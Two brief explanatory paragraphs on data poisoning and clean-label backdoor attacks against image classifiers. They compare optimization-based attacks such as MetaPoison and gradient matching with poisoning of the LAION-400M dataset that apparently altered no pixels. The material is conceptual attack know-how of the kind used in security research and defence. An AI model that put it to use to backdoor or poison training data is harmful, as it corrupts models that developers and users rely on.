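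Closed-form triggers can plant clean-label backdoors in image classifiers, so clean labels alone do not make optimization necessary. Attacks are harder when they must combine clean labels with a chosen, unaltered target image and a victim trained from scratch. The successful attacks of this kind, such as MetaPoison and gradient matching, all optimize the poisoned images. Training from scratch makes the attack harder because the attacker can't rely on the victim's features staying fixed.

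Poisoning is much easier without the clean-label requirement that images match their labels. In the LAION-400M simulation, Carlini and colleagues caused targeted errors in a model trained from scratch, apparently without optimizing any pixels. The poisoned images did not have to match their captions, because nobody checks hundreds of millions of captions by hand. An attacker who wants the same result on a small, carefully checked dataset would probably need to optimize the pixels.
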